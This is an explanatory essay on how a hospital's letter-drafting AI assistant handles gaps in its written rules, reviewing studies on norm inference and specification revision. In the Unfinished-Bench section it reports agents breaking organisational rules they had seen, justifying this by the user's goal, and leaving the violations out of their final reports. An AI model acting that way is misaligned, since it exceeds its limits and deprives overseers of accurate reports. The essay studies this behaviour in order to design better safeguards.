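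The assistant could ask the ward doctor, who probably knows. But the question interrupts her, and if she is busy with an emergency, the letter is delayed. If the assistant asks too often, doctors may start clicking "yes" without reading. They can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

Declining to draft the letter keeps the news off the patient's phone, but the doctor may not have time to write the letter herself until Monday. Until she does, the patient has no written instructions for his antibiotics, and a family doctor who sees him on Saturday won't know about the scan.

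The assistant could instead infer that doctors here break such news in person, and leave the shadow out of the patient's copy of the letter while keeping it in the family doctor's. If it is right, nobody loses any time. But if a doctor had already told the man at lunch, his letter will omit the one appointment he is worried about, and he may think the clinic has forgotten him. The assistant would also be keeping a finding from a patient, which nobody at the hospital has decided software may do.

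Finally, the assistant could write the full letter and report what it did. A note at the top of the draft helps if the doctor reads it before she signs, but a line in a weekly report comes too late, because the man has already read the letter alone at home. Acting first is reasonable for choices that people can reverse, such as which heading to put a test under.

The team can compare asking with guessing. Let q be the chance that the assistant's guess is right, h the harm of a wrong guess and a the cost of a question. Asking is better when

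(1 − q) × h > a

Suppose the harm of asking a question, such as the trouble of an extra phone call, counts as 1, and the harm of learning about a possible cancer from a phone counts as 50. The assistant should then ask unless it is more than 98 percent sure, since 1 − 1/50 is 0.98. It should never ask about a choice of abbreviation, where a wrong guess does less harm than a question. The team should set h, the harm of a wrong guess, itself, because an assistant that underestimates a harm will not ask about it. The formula also relies on the assistant knowing how sure it should be.

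For this patient, combining responses works better than any single one. The assistant drafts both copies and the doctor signs them. The family doctor's copy goes out at once, while the patient's copy waits until the doctor has answered the question. The patient still leaves with his antibiotic instructions on paper. This delays only the irreversible step, which is giving him his copy. The hospital could have covered this case without foreseeing the lung shadow by writing a general rule that the assistant holds any irreversible step no other rule covers, and asks.

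### Can AI agents infer unwritten norms?

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when instructions leave social norms unstated. In 550 simulated scenes, a model sees a room or street from a character's viewpoint and plans how to reach an everyday goal, which it can do politely or rudely. For example, when the instruction mentions only a destination across the road, the model can use the crossing or walk straight through the traffic. The 11 types of task include waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and washing a used dish.

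Zhao and colleagues gave the scenes to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. They followed the norm 43.9 percent of the time when the instruction named a broad category such as traffic rules, and 63.8 percent when it stated the rule itself. No model washed the dish unprompted, although they reached the stated goal in 64.7 percent of those trials. They may have stopped because they had reached that goal, rather than because they lacked information about the norm.

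A further experiment with Gemini 3 Pro suggests that models have learned more norms than they apply. Giving it five general norms retrieved from a bank of 150,000 raised compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. A description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of any norm, raised it to 67.1 percent. Apparently the model could behave appropriately once the description pointed out what mattered in the scene. But a person wrote the descriptions and chose which facts to include, so the descriptions gave away part of the answer. Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant. For the hospital, the result is a reason to give the assistant the facts about each patient that could change what is acceptable, such as when the patient will see the letter and what doctors have told him, rather than a longer handbook of etiquette.

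The norms in NormAct are familiar, but a hospital also has local customs that no model could have read about, such as the clerk's phone call about "please chase". In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn such customs on the job. They invented 50 arbitrary norms for small simulated communities, such as a café where people queue in a zigzag or may leave only by a particular door. A newcomer run by a language model spends 200 steps doing its own errands there. A red X visible to everyone marks anyone who breaks the norm. The newcomer then carries its final belief about the norm into new episodes, where it succeeds only if it completes its task without breaking the norm.

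Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of episodes in the layout where it had learned, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The human score was 88 percent, but it uses the best performance observed for each norm, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but is a poor guide to how well an average person would do.

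The models learned most after breaking the norm themselves, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that it must keep its distance from members of other groups. It then observed other agents make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this, but dropped the rule only after receiving a red X itself. People who took the test reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

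Learning this way would harm patients, since each of the assistant's own violations is a letter that has already upset or endangered someone. The hospital also gives worse feedback than the simulation. The man with the shadow may complain to a nurse on Saturday, but the software never receives a red X. However, Li and colleagues deliberately made their norms arbitrary, and a model may do better with customs that have an obvious purpose.

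In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joins a group of models that discuss exam questions under a made-up norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." A record of past discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even with a frontier model from Anthropic. The newcomer did better when Wynn and colleagues added a separate module that compared messages, guessed the norm and edited its reply.

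They then gave some members harmless personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied the habits along with the norm. One module, prompted to describe a norm that required a single symbol, listed that symbol, another symbol and two stray words, with a made-up purpose for each. When copying had a downside, because replies were limited to 200 words and one habit was to start with a sonnet, the newcomer's accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply. Young children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

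Wynn and colleagues think more scale alone won't stop models from mistaking habits for norms. However, the newcomer in their study was a small model, and Li and colleagues found less of this problem in a large one. When they added an unrelated habit to eight communities whose norms GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly, the model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score in six of the eight. These were its eight best cases, so the disagreement remains open. An assistant that learns from the hospital's letters could make the same mistake. "Please chase" prompts the clerk to make a phone call, while one consultant's habit of leaving out patients' jobs has no effect, but the letters alone don't show this difference.

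### When the rule exists but not in the instruction

Sometimes the instruction omits a rule that the organisation has written down in another document. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 work assignments set in seven invented organisations, including a health system and a payments company. In each assignment, the agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. For example, a user might ask it to send a batch of payments when the finance procedure requires two signatures and one payment has only one. The user and the people who could approve an exception are away, so the agent has to leave the job unfinished and report back.

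Twelve open models broke a rule in 32.2 percent of runs when it appeared in an internal document, and in 4.7 percent when the user stated it in the instruction. When the software also told the agent to keep going until the job was done, the figures rose to 43.6 and 8.5 percent. Under that condition, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0 percent of runs, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 percent.

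The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent used any work tool, and in most of a sample that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. The study is therefore evidence about how agents prioritize between rules and goals, and doesn't show what they do when they can't find a rule. The agents' final reports often didn't mention the violation, which also weakens the case for letting agents act and then report.

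Stating the rule to the agent helped in all three studies that tried it. The measures differ, so only the two figures within each row can be compared.

| Study | What counts as success | Rule not in the instruction | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, three models | Follows the norm | 24.7% | 63.8% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Completes the task with no violation | 44.0% | 90.7% |
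| Lee and colleagues, 12 models, no added pressure | Does not break the rule | 67.8% | 95.3% |

This gives the hospital a strong reason to keep eliciting and writing down norms, even though the list will never be complete. It also suggests putting the few rules that prevent serious harm in the assistant's instructions, not only in a policy folder it can open.

### Is a literal reading safer?

Some people would forbid the assistant to infer norms at all. They argue that nobody has approved an inferred norm or can inspect it before it takes effect. It may change when the developer updates the model, and it may be a bad norm, like the London habit of leaving X-rays for the next shift. If the assistant follows only written rules, anyone can predict what it will do by reading them.

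The usual reply is that reading the specification literally is also a choice. If the assistant tells the man about the shadow because no rule forbids it, it is following the rule that anything the hospital hasn't forbidden is allowed. Nobody approved that rule either, and the doctors would have rejected it if someone had proposed it in the workshop.

The reply shows that literal reading is not neutral, but it is still easier to audit. A reviewer can trace the bad letter to a missing rule and add one. If the assistant had hidden the shadow because of an inference, she might not find out that it had made one. But literal reading becomes unpredictable when the text is ambiguous. Sirqueira and Faciroli warn that one interpretation of an ambiguous requirement can spread through software, tests and documentation when AI produces all three. If one model drafted the hospital's letters and wrote the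 tests for them, it could take "stopped" to mean "stopped for good" in both places, and every test would pass.

A hospital could reasonably let the assistant act on inferred norms under three conditions. The assistant may use them to delay or query something, but never to override a written rule. It must record each norm in a sentence that staff can read, such as "Held the patient's copy because the record doesn't show that anyone has discussed the scan." A person must confirm or reject each norm within a fixed time. By the English judges' test, a norm is a good candidate for the specification if ward doctors, family doctors and patients would all say "of course". If one group hesitates, the assistant has found a disagreement and should not settle it alone.

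The sentence in the log is only the assistant's report about itself, and Lee and colleagues' results show that such reports can leave things out. So someone also has to check letters for which the assistant logged nothing.

### How AI developers handle the gaps in their own documents

The company that built the underlying model has its own rules for how the model should behave. When the hospital's specification doesn't cover a situation, the developer's rules may determine what happens.

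OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gave them and directs the model to follow their intent as well as their wording. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It sets a few absolute limits, explains the reasons for most of its other guidance, and directs Claude to resolve unclear passages in the way that best fits the document as a whole.

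A ranking of authority gives a clear answer when two instructions conflict, which makes decisions easier to check afterwards. It helps less with the lung shadow, because nobody gave an instruction about it and the model has to guess what the hospital would want. A model that knows why honesty and kindness matter can apply those reasons in any situation, but two careful readers of the same reasons could still disagree about whether to hold the letter. With either approach, the model still wouldn't know whether a doctor had spoken to the patient at lunch.

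Both companies expect to revise their documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced one major update, made in response to external feedback and the company's own research, and reported early results on how well models adhered to the text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises and what relationships with teenage users are appropriate. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance written for models that preceded the current reasoning models.

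Revisions like these can change how the hospital's assistant behaves even if the hospital hasn't changed its specification. For example, an assistant running on a model trained on the new text might start adding a sentence about its own limits to patients' letters. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier for notice of such updates.

Developers write for hundreds of millions of people and can't collect the customs of one ward, so their documents have to stay general. Collecting those customs is the part of the gap that the hospital is best placed to fill.

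### A working procedure for revision

The hospital needs a routine for revising the specification when cases reveal gaps in it. The assistant can start by logging each question it asks, each draft it declines and each norm it infers, and staff can add a letter to the log with one click when a draft surprises them. Some gaps won't appear in the log because the assistant guessed and nobody noticed. To catch these, the team can have the assistant draft a sample of letters several times. If one version of the lung letter mentions the shadow and another leaves it out, the specification probably doesn't settle whether to mention it, though agreement between versions doesn't prove that it does.

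Next, someone sorts the cases by cause, since different causes need different remedies. An invented month of 60 cases might look like this.

| Cause | Example | Cases | Who settles it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the norm down | The lung shadow | 9 | Doctors and patients | A new rule with examples |
| Nobody settled a trade-off | Fourteen new medicines and a one-page limit | 6 | The medical director, after hearing each group | A decided case, with its cost |
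| An assumption failed | A temporary file hides an allergy | 4 | The records clerk and a pharmacist | A check, or a change on the ward |
| The wording is ambiguous | "Stopped" | 11 | The specialist and the developer | The wording |
| The rule exists, but the assistant didn't apply it | A policy in the hospital handbook | 30 | The developers | The assistant's instructions or software |

In this example, half the cases aren't gaps in the rules, so adding text for them would only make the specification longer. Sirqueira and Faciroli call the build-up of incomplete, redundant and inconsistent text "specification debt", by analogy with the shortcuts in software that make later changes harder. OpenAI's removal of old guidance is a sensible model. The hospital could give every rule a review date and delete those that no longer have any effect.

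The team then takes the cases back to the people they affect. Ward doctors will probably say that a doctor should always break the news about a shadow in person. Some patients may disagree because they would rather read it on Friday evening than wait until somebody has time to ring. The team would not have learned this by inferring the norm from doctors' behaviour, which does not show what patients want. A possible compromise is to ask patients on admission how they want to hear about serious results and record the answer.

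The amendment should include both a rule and cases on either side of it:

- Rule: If a draft mentions a possible new cancer and the record doesn't show that someone has told the patient, hold the patient's copy and ask the ward doctor. Send the family doctor's copy as soon as she signs it.
- Exception: The patient has asked to see all results at once.
- Hold: A first scan shows a shadow, and the record contains no note of a conversation.
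- Don't hold: The patient has had treatment for lung cancer for three years, and the scan shows no change.

Without the last case, the assistant might hold every letter that contains the word "cancer". Zhao and colleagues found a version of this problem. As their instructions became more explicit, models overlooked the norm less often, but the share of trials in which they sacrificed either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 percent. After an amendment, the hospital should test whether the assistant follows the new rule and still gets letters out. It should also rerun the old tests, because a rule about holding copies could easily conflict with the one about having the draft ready within a minute.

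How often to publish amendments is also a trade-off. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell observe that a community's rules must be stable enough for members to predict what others will accept, and flexible enough to deal with new events. If the drafts changed every few days, doctors would no longer know what to check. The hospital could publish ordinary amendments once a month and make urgent safety changes on the same day.

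### Does revision work?

The evidence is stronger for individual steps of the procedure than for the procedure as a whole. The three studies in the earlier table suggest that once a team has identified a missing rule, stating it in the instruction makes agents more likely to follow it. But RubricCraft's mixed results show that revising a text can also make it worse.

OpenAI's adherence results measure only how closely a model follows its specification. A model can closely follow a revision that was a mistake, so evaluators also have to measure what happens to the people affected. The number of logged cases can also mislead. If the assistant asks 40 questions in March and 15 in June, the specification may have improved, or the assistant may have started guessing too often.

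The hospital could run a trial to find out whether regularly revising the specification helps. Six wards would use a specification that the team revises every month, and six similar wards would keep the launch version. All twelve would receive urgent safety changes. After six months, pharmacists who don't know which version produced each letter would read 300 letters from each group. They would count the letters with a problem that no rule covered, the letters that went out late, and the cases where a patient came to harm or had to phone for an explanation. Each group would also draft letters for the same twenty invented patients, none of whom resembles a case in the log. If the revised specification does better only on kinds of patient already in the log, the revisions fix known gaps without making new ones less likely.
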